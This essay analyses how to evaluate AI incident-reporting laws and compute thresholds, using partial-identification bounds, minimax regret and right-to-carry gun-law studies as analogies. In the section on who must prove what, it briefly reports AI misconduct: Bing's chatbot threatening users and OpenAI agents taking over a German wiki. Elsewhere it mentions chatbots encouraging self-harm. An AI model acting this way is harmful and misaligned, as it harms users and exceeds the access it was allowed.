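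Choosing some cases by lottery would remove the first of these problems, because no developer could avoid selection by saying less. It would also make comparisons between investigated and uninvestigated developers fairer. But to measure deterrence, officials would have to give some groups of developers a higher chance of investigation than others and compare the groups. With perhaps 20 covered developers, a group containing a fifth of them would have only four companies, so a single incident would change the group's incident rate by 25 percentage points.

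## Whether the rules reduce harm

A rule can cover the right developers, bring in reports and lead to investigations without preventing much harm. Analysts can put bounds on how much harm it prevents by working out how much of the harm each step from rule to result could affect. They can also do this by comparing places or periods with and without the rule.

### Multiplying the steps

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that incident reporting should help because it tells regulators about past harms and unanticipated risks. The table gives invented ranges for the steps between a rule and the harm it prevents.

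| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all harm that comes from covered models | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of that harm about which a warning reaches the regulator | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of the harm with a warning on which somebody acts in time | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of the harm with timely action that the action prevents | 0.2 | 1 |
| Share of all harm averted | 0.002 | 0.36 |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, and multiplying the highest gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.36. The rule therefore prevents between 0.2 and 36 per cent of the harm that would occur without it.

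The upper figure is 180 times the lower one, and it would still be 100 times the lower if the analyst knew exactly how much harm covered models cause. Good evidence on how often officials act in time would narrow the range much more.

Each range after the first must describe only the harm that meets the conditions of the earlier steps. If officials act in time on half of all warnings, but most of those warnings concern uncovered models, the share for covered models could be far below half. The shares must also measure harm rather than incidents. If developers report nine incidents out of ten, but the tenth causes 80 per cent of the harm, the regulator has been warned about only 20 per cent of it.

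Incident reports can also come too late to prevent harm. Most incidents that developers must report under the state laws involve death or injury, so a report will usually help prevent only later accidents with the same cause, not the first one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because this makes reporting more consistent and comprehensive. But a narrow definition can also leave officials with no warning of most harm.

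The calculation leaves out any harm the rule prevents by making developers more careful before something goes wrong. In the formal model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), the extra care a reporting duty produces depends on ρ × μ, where ρ is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a usable form and μ is the scale of the enforcement the developer faces if it does. Halving both reduces the product by three-quarters, so a duty with poor reporting and weak follow-up deters little. To include deterrence in the invented example, suppose that extra care prevents up to a fifth of the harm from covered models and that warnings can prevent some of the rest. The most harm the rule could avert rises to 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 47 per cent, while the least stays at 0.2 per cent.

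### When the overlap is unknown

An analyst may know that covered models cause 80 per cent of harm and that developers report warnings about 70 per cent of harm, but not how much harm falls into both groups. Multiplying the two figures gives 56 per cent, which is right only if developers report warnings about the same share of harm from covered models as from uncovered ones.

Without that assumption, the overlap is between 50 and 70 per cent. Out of every 100 units of harm, 20 come from uncovered models. Even if there were warnings about all 20, the other 50 units with warnings would have to come from covered models. The overlap can't exceed 70, because there are warnings about only 70 units. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For two shares a and b, they are:

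- lowest overlap = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- highest overlap = the smaller of a and b

An overlap of 56 per cent is probably too low for the AI laws, because they put the duty to report on covered developers. If nobody else reports, the overlap is the full 70 per cent.

With four steps, the lowest possible overlap is the sum of the shares minus 3, or 0 if that is negative, and the highest is the smallest share. Suppose the figures in the earlier table were separate shares of all harm. If every share took its highest value, the rule would avert between 20 per cent (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 1 − 3 = 0.2) and 50 per cent of harm. If every share took its lowest value, the rule would avert between 0 and 10 per cent. A legislator who knows only the separate ranges can conclude only that the rule averts between 0 and 50 per cent of harm, and can no longer be sure that it averts any.

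### Harm that moves to other developers

None of these calculations can show a rule increasing harm, because they multiply shares or calculate the overlap between them, and the result is never negative. Using them therefore assumes that the rule does no damage. But a rule might raise covered developers' costs or delay their models, and some of their customers might switch to uncovered developers with weaker safeguards.

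Even a little switching to uncovered models could change the conclusion. Suppose covered models cause 50 of every 100 units of harm, and the rule averts only 0.2 units, the lowest figure in the example. If 1 per cent of the use of covered models moves to uncovered models that do twice as much harm per use, harm from covered models falls by 0.5 units and harm from uncovered models rises by 1. The net increase of 0.5 units exceeds the 0.2 that the rule averts. With up to this much switching, the rule's effect could range from increasing harm by about 0.3 per cent to reducing it by 36 per cent.

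The rule would still reduce harm if warnings averted more than about 1 per cent of the harm from covered models. A legislature worried about displacement would therefore need to ask how many customers would leave and how well officials would use the warnings.

### Right-to-carry laws in Virginia

The other approach is to take recorded outcomes and estimate what they would have been under a different law. Economists have done this for decades with American right-to-carry laws, which require a state to let almost anyone who meets basic conditions carry a concealed handgun. These laws might deter criminals who fear an armed victim, or they might make confrontations deadlier.

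*How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (Manski and Pepper, 2015) uses FBI state crime rates for 1970 to 2007. It focuses on Virginia, which passed a right-to-carry law in 1989, and compares it with Maryland, which did not pass one during the period. From 1988 to 1990, murders per 100,000 people rose from 7.75 to 8.81 in Virginia and from 9.63 to 11.55 in Maryland. To find the law's effect in 1990, an analyst needs the murder rate Virginia would have had without the law.

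| Assumption about Virginia without the law | Its murder rate in 1990 | Effect of the law | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate as in 1988 | 7.75 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Same rate as Maryland in 1990 | 11.55 | −2.74 | 2.74 |
| Same change since 1988 as Maryland | 9.67 | −0.86 | 0.86 |

The law increased murder under one assumption and reduced it under the other two. The earlier records are also evidence against all three assumptions. Before 1989, when neither state had the law, the two states' murder rates varied from year to year, differed from each other and did not change in step.

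Manski and Pepper therefore replaced each exact assumption with a bounded-variation assumption. If Virginia's murder rate without the law would have been within 2 of its 1988 level, the effect lies between −0.94 and 3.06. If that rate would have been within 3 of Maryland's, the effect lies between −5.74 and 0.26. Neither assumption alone shows whether the law increased or reduced murder.

Two loose assumptions can together give a definite answer. If Virginia's murder rate without the law would have been within 2 of its own 1988 rate and within 2 of Maryland's 1990 rate, it would have been between 9.55 and 9.75, which means the law reduced it by between 0.74 and 0.94. However, limits that add up to less than 3.80 contradict each other, because Virginia's 1988 rate and Maryland's 1990 rate are 3.80 apart.

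To choose their limits, Manski and Pepper measured how far each exact assumption had failed before 1989. For murder, Virginia's rate had changed by as much as 2.0 from one year to the next, and had differed from Maryland's by as much as 2.7. The changes in the two states had differed by as much as 2.3. With this last limit, they could not tell whether most effects were increases or decreases, so they also tried 1.2, which had held in about three-quarters of the earlier years. They also assumed that, without the law, Virginia's crime rates would have been no higher than Maryland's, and would have been at or above their 1988 levels until 1996 and at or below them from 1999. The table shows some of the resulting effects, in crimes per 100,000 people.

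| Crime | Effect in 1995 | Effect in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | −3.5 to −1.2 | −1.7 to −0.8 |
| Rape | −8.3 to −1.8 | 7.4 to 14.0 |
| Aggravated assault | −43.6 to 24.5 | 11.7 to 79.9 |
| Robbery | −131.2 to −76.7 | 2.6 to 57.1 |
| Burglary | None: the assumptions conflict | 45.0 to 179.8 |

On these assumptions, the law reduced robbery in 1995 but increased it in 2005, so a single figure for its effect would be misleading. For burglary in 1995, at least one of the assumptions must be false, because no burglary rate that Virginia could have had without the law satisfies all of them.

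Burglary also shows how limits can go out of date. Under one set of assumptions, Virginia's burglary rate without the law would have stayed within 206 of its 1988 level, because it had never changed by more than that in a single year. This implied that the law had reduced the 2005 rate by at least 212. But burglary in Maryland fell by nearly half between 1988 and 2005 without such a law, so much of Virginia's fall might have happened anyway. When Manski and Pepper used Maryland's fall as a guide and allowed the two states' changes to differ by up to 136, the estimated effect ranged from a reduction of 24 to an increase of 248. The two results do not overlap, so at least one set of assumptions is wrong.

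### Hundreds of models and two directions

Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2015) studied the same kind of law in *Model Uncertainty and the Effect of Shall-Issue Right-to-Carry Laws on Crime*, using county records from 1979 to 2000. They built 624 statistical models for violent crime and 624 for property crime by combining choices such as which county characteristics to control for and whether the law's effect may grow over time. They dropped the half that gave more weight to populous counties, because those models fitted the records much worse.

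In about half of the remaining 312 models, the laws increased crime, and in the rest they reduced it. The estimates ranged from a 15 per cent fall to a 26 per cent rise for violent crime, and from a 19 per cent fall to a 35 per cent rise for property crime. Whether a model allowed crime to affect laws and arrest rates mattered especially for violent crime. Almost all the models that assumed no such effect showed a reduction, while most of those that allowed for it showed an increase. Researchers evaluating AI laws face the same choice, since legislatures may pass them because incidents are rising.

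Durlauf and colleagues then averaged the models, weighting them equally at first and then adjusting the weights by how well each fitted the records. For violent crime, one model received 90.1 per cent of the weight and a nearly identical one received 9.9 per cent. In both, the laws increased violent crime. These weights don't settle the question, because a model can fit recorded crime well and still be wrong about how much crime there would have been without the laws. Durlauf and colleagues advise caution about basing policy on any single model.

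Longer records and more changes in state law eventually produced strong evidence that right-to-carry laws increase violent crime, according to Bondy, Cai and Donohue (2023) in *Estimating the effect of U.S. concealed carry laws on homicide*. The research organisation RAND now gives its highest evidence rating to the finding that these laws increase homicide. This consensus took decades to emerge, and Bondy and colleagues note that legislators often have to decide long before such evidence exists.

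The later findings are in tension with the reductions in murder that Manski and Pepper found for Virginia. Virginia may differ from the average state, but Maryland may also have been a worse guide to Virginia than their limits allowed. Readers who trust the national evidence have some reason to suspect that it was.

### The same comparison for AI laws

Suppose a place with an AI law has 6 serious incidents in a year and a place of the same size without one has 9 (these numbers are invented). If their incident counts would have differed by at most g without the law, the first place would have had between 9 − g and 9 + g incidents. The law therefore changed its count by between −3 − g and −3 + g.

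| Largest gap between the places without the law | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | −5 | −1 |
| 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | −7 | 1 |

The analyst can conclude that the law reduced incidents only if the gap is below 3. The same formula works for comparing two periods in one place. In that case, g is the most the number of incidents would have changed between them without the law.

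Manski and Pepper could base their limits on 19 years of crime records from before Virginia's law, but AI analysts have no comparable records. Any limit they choose will also go out of date faster than Virginia's burglary limit did, because frontier training compute grows quickly.

These bounds also assume that a law in one place does not affect incidents in the other. If the law instead pushed up to one incident into the other place, that place would have had 8 or 9 incidents without it. The law's effect where it applies then lies between −3 − g and −2 + g, so we can now conclude that it reduced incidents there only if the gap g is below 2. The legislature should also count any displaced incident against the law.

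### Why the state laws are hard to compare

Gun laws apply to people in a particular state, but the AI laws apply to developers whose products people use everywhere. If California's law leads a company to make its model safer, Texans who use the model benefit too. Suppose the law reduced incidents from 9 to 6 in each state. A comparison would show no difference between them, and an analyst who thought the states were very similar would confidently report that the law had no effect. The comparison is more useful if developers make separate versions of their models for separate markets, as Christoph thinks they might do with paperwork.

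*Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (Ben-Michael, Doucette and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of spillover among the things that a comparison of states has to rule out. It also requires the states in each group to have the same policy. Researchers can group similar laws and estimate their average effect, or separate them and have fewer places in each group. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider even a sample of 51 jurisdictions, the 50 states and Washington, D.C., a limitation. An analyst of AI laws has three states and the European Union to study, and their rules differ in deadlines, definitions and thresholds.

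The staggered start dates give limited help in measuring whether the rules reduce harm. When California's was the only state reporting duty in force, the European duties already applied to many of the same companies, and the other two state laws start together. Manski and Pepper note that bounded-variation assumptions provide no information when every place has the same unchanging policy. Most American states will still have no such law, but they can't serve as a comparison group if their residents use models from the same covered developers.

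Small numbers of incidents are another difficulty. If 15 incidents fell at random on two places with equal risk, they would split 9 to 6 or more unevenly about 61 per cent of the time. Manski and Pepper report no margins of error because their data cover the states they are studying, rather than a sample from a larger group. That is reasonable for asking what happened in Virginia, but a legislature deciding about catastrophic AI risk also wants to know what could have happened, and a few years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about that.

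Reporting rules also change the records that analysts would use to evaluate those rules. If reporting is more complete where the law applies, a place with the law can record more incidents than a place without it, even if it had fewer. Gun researchers have a milder version of this problem because the FBI's figures depend on which police departments submit data. For homicides, they can use death certificates, which Ben-Michael and colleagues consider much less prone to undercounting.

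AI analysts instead have public databases of incidents, built mostly from news reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that raw counts depend on how often people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how much harm each use causes. They searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024, which they took to represent two cases, and 12 for 2025, which they took to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides, but the 2025 entries included safety tests and an account based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users, so the totals can't show how much the harm grew.

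Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals, because a bias that stays the same in both periods largely cancels out. But a new reporting law is likely to change that bias just when an analyst wants to measure the law's effect. Companies' own disclosures are no more stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a careful developer can look worse than a careless one.

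Incident counts under the new laws will not match those in public databases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that recent regulations define narrower categories of harm than the databases, some of which also include near misses.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compares 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 with provisions of the EU AI Act and two other frameworks. Compliance with the AI Act's provisions was 17 times higher when an organisation had detected the incident internally. According to the study, selection bias may explain this, since organisations that monitor their systems may be more careful in other ways. The study also can't show whether compliance prevents incidents, because its data include only incidents.

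Better records would resemble those California keeps on self-driving cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's mandatory collision reports and records of miles driven to calculate collisions per mile. The paper compares these records with a public database that had only 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, and incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in it. Because of this delay, an analyst relying on such a database would think the most recent months were safer than they were. For general-purpose models, the equivalent of miles driven would be how much people use each model and for what, but Mengesha and colleagues find that such figures are rarely public.

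## Choosing a rule when its effects are known only as ranges

Legislatures have to decide on a rule even when the range for its effect includes both harm and benefit, because leaving the law unchanged is also a decision. Decision theorists have proposed several criteria for such choices. Applying different criteria to the same figures can lead to different laws, so the assumptions behind each criterion matter.

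### Four criteria and one table

In this invented example, a legislature compares three possible rules with having no rule. Each rule's net benefit depends on whether developers comply with it or avoid it.

| Option | Net benefit if developers comply | Net benefit if they avoid the rule | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Low threshold | 10 | −6 | −6 | 6 |
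| High threshold | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Reporting duty without staff | 5 | −2 | −2 | 5 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The high threshold dominates the reporting duty without staff because it is worth one point more whatever developers do. Someone who saw only the two ranges, −1 to 6 and −2 to 5, would miss this because the ranges overlap. According to Manski, decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, and the hard part is choosing among the rest.

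A legislature that can estimate the probability p that developers comply can compare the rules by expected value, the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities. The expected value is 16p − 6 for the low threshold and 7p − 1 for the high threshold. The low threshold is best if p is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The high threshold is best between 1/7 and 5/9, and having no rule is best below 1/7.

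Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible result is best, and it needs no probabilities. Here that option is to have no rule. Under maximin, any rule that might do even slight harm ranks below having no rule, however much good it might do.

Harm that no option affects can also change which option maximin selects. Suppose developers comply only when AI has become visibly dangerous, so that there are 30 more units of harm in that case whichever option the legislature picks. The first column becomes −30, −20, −24 and −25, and maximin now selects the low threshold, even though the differences between the options are the same as before.

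Minimax regret depends only on those differences. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same case. If developers comply, the high threshold is worth 6 and the low threshold 10, so the high threshold has a regret of 4. If they avoid the rule, the high threshold is worth −1, compared with 0 for no rule, so its regret is 1. The largest regret is 4 for the high threshold, 6 for the low threshold and 10 for no rule. The high threshold is the minimax regret choice because its largest regret is the smallest of the three.

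Manski favours minimax regret because an option whose largest regret is small is close to the best choice in every case. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, found some support for it when they compared it with maximin on random tables of costs between 0 and 1, with three options and two equally likely cases. The average cost was about 0.33 with minimax regret and 0.34 with maximin. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to decide each year which reinforcements of the electricity network to start.

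When there are only two options, minimax regret can be calculated from the ends of the range alone. In the earlier invented example, covering every model instead of none changed the share of models with an incident by between −62 and 38 percentage points. Covering every model could therefore lead to incidents in as many as 38 more models per hundred, while covering none could fail to prevent incidents in as many as 62. If the rule costs nothing, the minimax-regret choice is to cover every model, because its largest possible regret is smaller.

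There is good reason to distrust that answer, because with two options minimax regret depends on the midpoint of the range. Without behavioural assumptions, the midpoint corresponds to a 50 per cent incident rate among unseen outcomes, far above the recorded rates of 10 and 20 per cent. Full coverage comes out ahead mainly because the rule already covers 60 per cent of models, so fewer outcomes under full coverage are unseen.

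The same thing happens with the juvenile offenders in Utah. *Econometrics For Decision Making* puts the largest regret at 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining no one, so the minimax-regret choice is to confine them all. An analyst who assumed random sentencing would confine none of them. Anyone using minimax regret should therefore first narrow the ranges with assumptions they find believable. For example, if covered and uncovered AI models differ in risk by at most 5 points, the middle of the range is the raw difference between their incident rates.

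### An extra option that changes the choice

Suppose a legislator now proposes a licensing scheme worth 18 if developers comply and −9 if they avoid it. The best result if developers comply rises from 10 to 18, so every other option's regret in that case rises by 8.

| Option | Regret if developers comply | Regret if they avoid the rule | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18 | 0 | 18 |
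| Low threshold | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| High threshold | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Reporting duty without staff | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| Licensing scheme | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Minimax regret now picks the low threshold. The legislature has rejected the licensing scheme, but considering it has changed the choice between the two thresholds. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret for this reason in 1954, because he thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others.

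Lobbyists could exploit this. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitably designed option can make minimax regret select any existing option that is the single best in at least one case. In the original table, a company that wants no rule could propose chip inspections worth −1 if developers would comply with the other rules and 10 if they would avoid them. The largest regret would then be 10 for no rule, 11 for the high threshold and for inspections, and 16 for the low threshold, so minimax regret would select the company's preferred option rather than the inspections it proposed.

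According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), adding a dominated option can't change what minimax regret selects. To change the selection, a lobbyist has to propose something that would be the best choice in at least one case. A legislature can therefore protect itself by checking whether the claimed benefits are believable.

Manski replies that this kind of consistency matters only if breaking it makes people worse off. When minimax regret selects a single option, no other option on the list dominates it. He also notes that Chernoff gave no argument for his view, and cites the economist Amartya Sen, who held that such axioms alone can't settle whether a way of choosing is sound.

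A Bayesian, who would assign probabilities to the cases, can reply that people may well be worse off. When licensing is an option, the low threshold never has the highest expected value, whatever the probability of compliance. If that probability is below 40 per cent, the high threshold or no rule is better, and above that, licensing is better. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example of a minimax choice that no assignment of probabilities would justify. They also prove that, with at least three options, any regret-based criterion that avoids Chernoff's objection amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

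The low threshold is also worse than a combination of two other options. If the legislature could apply the high threshold in half of cases and licensing in the other half, the average result would be 12 if developers complied and −5 if they avoided the rules, compared with 10 and −6 for the low threshold. Manski's defence holds only for the options on the list, so a legislature that can combine options should list the combinations too.

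But the legislature cannot learn the probability of compliance from any of this. Manski points out that Leonard Savage's argument for expected value, the best known, shows that people whose choices are consistent in certain ways act as if they assigned probabilities to outcomes. Those probabilities describe a pattern of choices and need not match how developers behave, so a legislature could choose consistently and still be badly wrong about compliance.

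Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners agree only on limits for the probabilities. Suppose everyone accepts that compliance is at least 30 per cent likely. At 30 per cent, the average results are 1.1 for the high threshold, 0 for no rule, −0.9 for licensing and −1.2 for the low threshold. All the rules do better as compliance becomes more likely, so 30 per cent is their worst case, and the high threshold has the best average there with or without licensing on the list. Any agreed minimum between 15 and 39 per cent leads to the same choice. This seems the best approach when experts can rule out extreme probabilities but can't agree on one figure.

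The choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of criterion. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners choose a single number, such as a compute threshold, at most two scenarios determine the minimax answer, provided the costs vary with the number in a fairly regular way. If an analyst models fifty scenarios of developers' behaviour, 48 of them might have no effect on the threshold. The two that do are likely to be extreme, so critics should examine them first.

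### Treating the threshold as a dose

Setting a compute threshold is like choosing a drug dose. Lowering the threshold applies more regulation, which may increase both the benefits and the side effects. Manski showed how to choose among doses when trials have tested only some of them (*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, 2023; final version in *Epidemiology*, 2025).

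Trials for drug approval usually compare one dose with a placebo or an existing treatment. For cancer drugs, the dose tested is often the highest one whose side effects doctors consider acceptable, so the trial doesn't show how well a smaller dose works. Manski assumes that a patient who stays free of disease at a low dose would also do so at a higher one, and that a patient who has side effects at a low dose would also have them at a higher one. Under these assumptions, the results for the tested doses limit the possible effects of a dose between them.

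In his numerical example, a patient's welfare is 1 with neither disease nor side effects, 0.75 with side effects only, 0.25 with disease only, and 0 with both. Average welfare is 0.44 without the drug and 0.65 at the full dose. At the intermediate dose, it could range from 0.27, if that dose has all the side effects and none of the benefit, to 0.81, if it has all the benefit and no side effects.

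If treatment costs nothing, a doctor who uses minimax regret gives the full dose, because its largest regret is 0.17 (0.81 − 0.65), compared with 0.38 for the intermediate dose. If the full dose costs 0.30 and the intermediate dose is free, the full dose is worth only 0.35 after costs, and the doctor gives the intermediate dose even though no trial has tested it.

With compute thresholds, the comparison works best for coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover 30 models and one of 10^26 would cover 10. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would then cover between 10 and 30. This holds even if some developers shrink their training runs to stay below the threshold, as long as none would cut its planned compute by two-thirds or more.

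The assumption about side effects is less safe. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations might cut it by a sixth to escape a threshold of 10^26, and so waste some of the model's potential. It would have to cut the run by more than 90 per cent to escape a threshold of 10^25, so it would probably train the model as planned and accept the duties. The stricter rule therefore causes less distortion for this developer, although it would cause more for a developer planning 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

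A lower threshold could also reduce the benefits. If an office with ten staff receives reports about 30 models instead of ten, it may miss a warning that it would otherwise have caught. The assumption that benefits rise as the threshold falls would be more believable if the legislature increased staff in line with coverage.

Manski's calculation also starts from known results at the tested doses, which come from randomised trials, but no one has run a trial of compute thresholds. Existing laws give only a range for the effect of any threshold, and they also differ in their duties and deadlines. An analyst who used Europe's threshold as the high dose and the American one as the low dose could mistake the effect of a deadline for the effect of the threshold. The dose method can therefore give useful limits on how many models an untried threshold would cover, but not yet on how much harm it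 would prevent.

### Different rules for different developers

A health agency, unlike a doctor with one patient, can give different patients different doses. In Manski's example with free treatment, an agency using minimax regret gives the intermediate dose to 31 per cent of patients and the full dose to the rest. This reduces the largest regret from 0.17 to 0.12.

Manski compares such diversification to an investor spreading money across assets. Giving everyone the same treatment risks a large error if that treatment is the wrong one. Dividing people between two treatments guarantees some error but limits its size. In the original table of AI rules, the legislature could apply the low threshold in a third of cases and the high one in two-thirds. The average result would be about 7.3 if developers complied and −2.7 if they avoided the rules. The largest regret would be about 2.7, compared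 with 4 for the high threshold alone.

Dividing people between treatments at random also creates an experiment. In what Manski calls adaptive diversification, an agency changes the shares as results come in. At each stage it applies minimax regret to what it knows then, so it doesn't ask today's patients to accept worse expected care for the sake of future ones.

People often object that similar cases should be treated the same. Manski answers that a lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand, though he accepts that their treatment then differs. The objection has force in Utah, where his formula would confine about 55 per cent of offenders, chosen at random. It is weaker when the rules impose paperwork on companies, but a developer assigned the stricter rule would still complain that the state had given its rivals an advantage.

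The main difficulty with AI developers is that there are so few of them, whereas Manski assumes a population so large that randomly chosen groups respond alike. The choice between the two thresholds would affect only developers with models that fall between them. Suppose there are 12 such developers and three of them pose most of the danger. If a lottery puts four of the 12 under the low threshold, there is about a 25 per cent chance that none of the dangerous three is among them. In that case, the legislature would have reduced its risk very little and learnt almost nothing about those three.

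The two groups would also affect each other, because customers can move to a developer under the looser rule. Each threshold could then have different effects than if it applied to every developer.

Large developers have to obey both the European and American laws, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds doesn't diversify regulation across separate groups of developers. Regulators would do better to diversify over something more numerous, such as test logs. A single developer may produce thousands of these, and regulators could choose at random which ones get a detailed audit.

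### Who has to prove what

Legislators rarely name a criterion. Instead, they argue about whether a rule's supporters or its opponents have to produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises various politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of a risk before governments commit to regulating it.

That group includes Governor Gavin Newsom, who wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from very advanced AI, and that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. Seventeen researchers say in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before governments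 pursue "highly committal policy".

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are easier to measure than others. For example, Microsoft published no report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A record without disasters can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. More recently, the public learnt from Reuters, not OpenAI, that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, which supports the point about disclosure.

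They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation, and note that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to companies. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Biased evidence could make a risk look larger or smaller than it is, so lawmakers have a reason to improve the evidence rather than assume the worst.

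The strongest part of Casper and colleagues' case is their distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They see a lack of evidence as a reason to pass process rules, because these rules can produce the evidence sceptics ask for. They note that the seventeen researchers also call for incident reporting, but without saying what part regulators should play in it. The two sides therefore disagree less about the AI laws, which mainly require documents and reports, than about bans or licences.

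Even a process rule produces little useful evidence if nobody reads the reports. In the invented table, the reporting duty without staff is worse than the high threshold in both cases. Sceptics can reasonably ask for a budget and a plan for using the reports before they agree to the rule.

The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Manski criticises the usual practice in medicine of keeping the existing treatment unless a trial shows a statistically significant advantage for the new one. This practice limits the probability of adopting a new treatment that is no better, commonly to 5 per cent, but ignores the size of the losses. He instead uses regret, which is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the resulting loss.

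Suppose the legislature has to choose between the high threshold and no rule, and will adopt the threshold only if a study passes such a test. The study is so small that it would detect a real benefit only 20 per cent of the time. If the threshold would help, the legislature has an 80 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it and losing 6 points, an average loss of 4.8 points. If the threshold would do harm, the legislature has at most a 5 per cent chance of adopting it and losing up to 1 point, an average loss of at most 0.05 points. Adopting the threshold without waiting for the study could lose at most 1 point, so demanding proof is a poor policy here.

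The answer changes if adopting a bad rule would do more harm than forgoing a good one. If a rule gains 1 point when it works and loses 6 when it doesn't, adopting it without a study risks the full 6-point loss, while using the test limits the average loss to 0.8 points. So a high standard of evidence makes sense for a rule that could do much more damage than it prevents, but is hard to defend for one that would do little damage if it failed.

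### Rules that can change

If a legislature can change a rule later, an early mistake does less harm. Suppose the invented figures are yearly and the legislature plans for five years. After the first year it learns whether developers comply, and then adopts the low threshold if they do or repeals the rule if they don't.

| Plan | Five-year total if developers comply | Five-year total if they avoid the rule | Largest regret |
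|---|---|---|---|
| No rule for five years | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Low threshold for five years | 50 | −30 | 30 |
| High threshold for five years | 30 | −5 | 20 |
| No rule for a year, then the better choice | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Low threshold for a year, then the better choice | 50 | −6 | 6 |
| High threshold for a year, then the better choice | 46 | −1 | 4 |

If the legislature can revise the high threshold, that threshold's largest regret falls from 20 to 4. Waiting a year without a rule is worse than starting with either threshold, even if the legislature learns as much by waiting as it would with a rule in force. It would probably learn less, because it can't observe whether developers comply with a rule until the rule exists. If it learned nothing and then adopted the high threshold, the largest regret would be 26.

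The gain depends on whether the legislature can learn how developers behave from the first year, and published counts of covered models aren't enough to show this. Developers may also behave differently while the legislature is watching. If they know that compliance will bring a lower threshold and avoidance will bring repeal, they have a reason to avoid the rule in the first year. The legislature can weaken this incentive by basing revisions partly on facts that no single developer controls, such as the compute used at the frontier or incidents that outsiders discover.

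The effect of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time, because training runs grow and training methods improve. Arnold and Bernardo warn that the threshold can therefore come to cover models that pose little risk while missing others that pose a lot. They think updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy.

The existing laws give different bodies the power to update the threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act (2024 text) requires the European Commission to amend it when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does so by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California gives a state department an advisory role, so the legislature would have to pass a new threshold itself. The European method should be faster, while the Californian one gives elected members more control and opponents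 more chances to block a change.

Arnold and Bernardo identify three obstacles to giving officials the power to update a rule. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its purpose, and the agency may lack the knowledge to choose well. They recommend regular reviews, advance notice, a competent agency with enough resources, and a clause stating the law's purpose. Such a clause might restrict updated rules to the most advanced models in at least one field, or to models that substantially increase a named risk. They also suggest that regulators could exempt a model that has been in use for months without contributing to that risk.

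A clause that limits updates to the most advanced models would reassure companies, but it could prevent officials from covering a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. The alternative wording, based on a named risk, avoids this problem and is better for a law meant to respond to what regulators learn. An exemption based on a few months without incidents makes more sense for frequent, minor harms than for rare catastrophes.

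Officials could also announce in advance how they will respond to findings, for example by promising to lower the threshold if audits find more than ten unreported incidents. This would give companies time to plan. Under minimax regret, however, the response that looked best in advance may no longer look best once the findings arrive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out conditions that define a version of minimax regret without this problem. More simply, a legislature can write the response into the law and require officials to publish their reasons if they depart from it.
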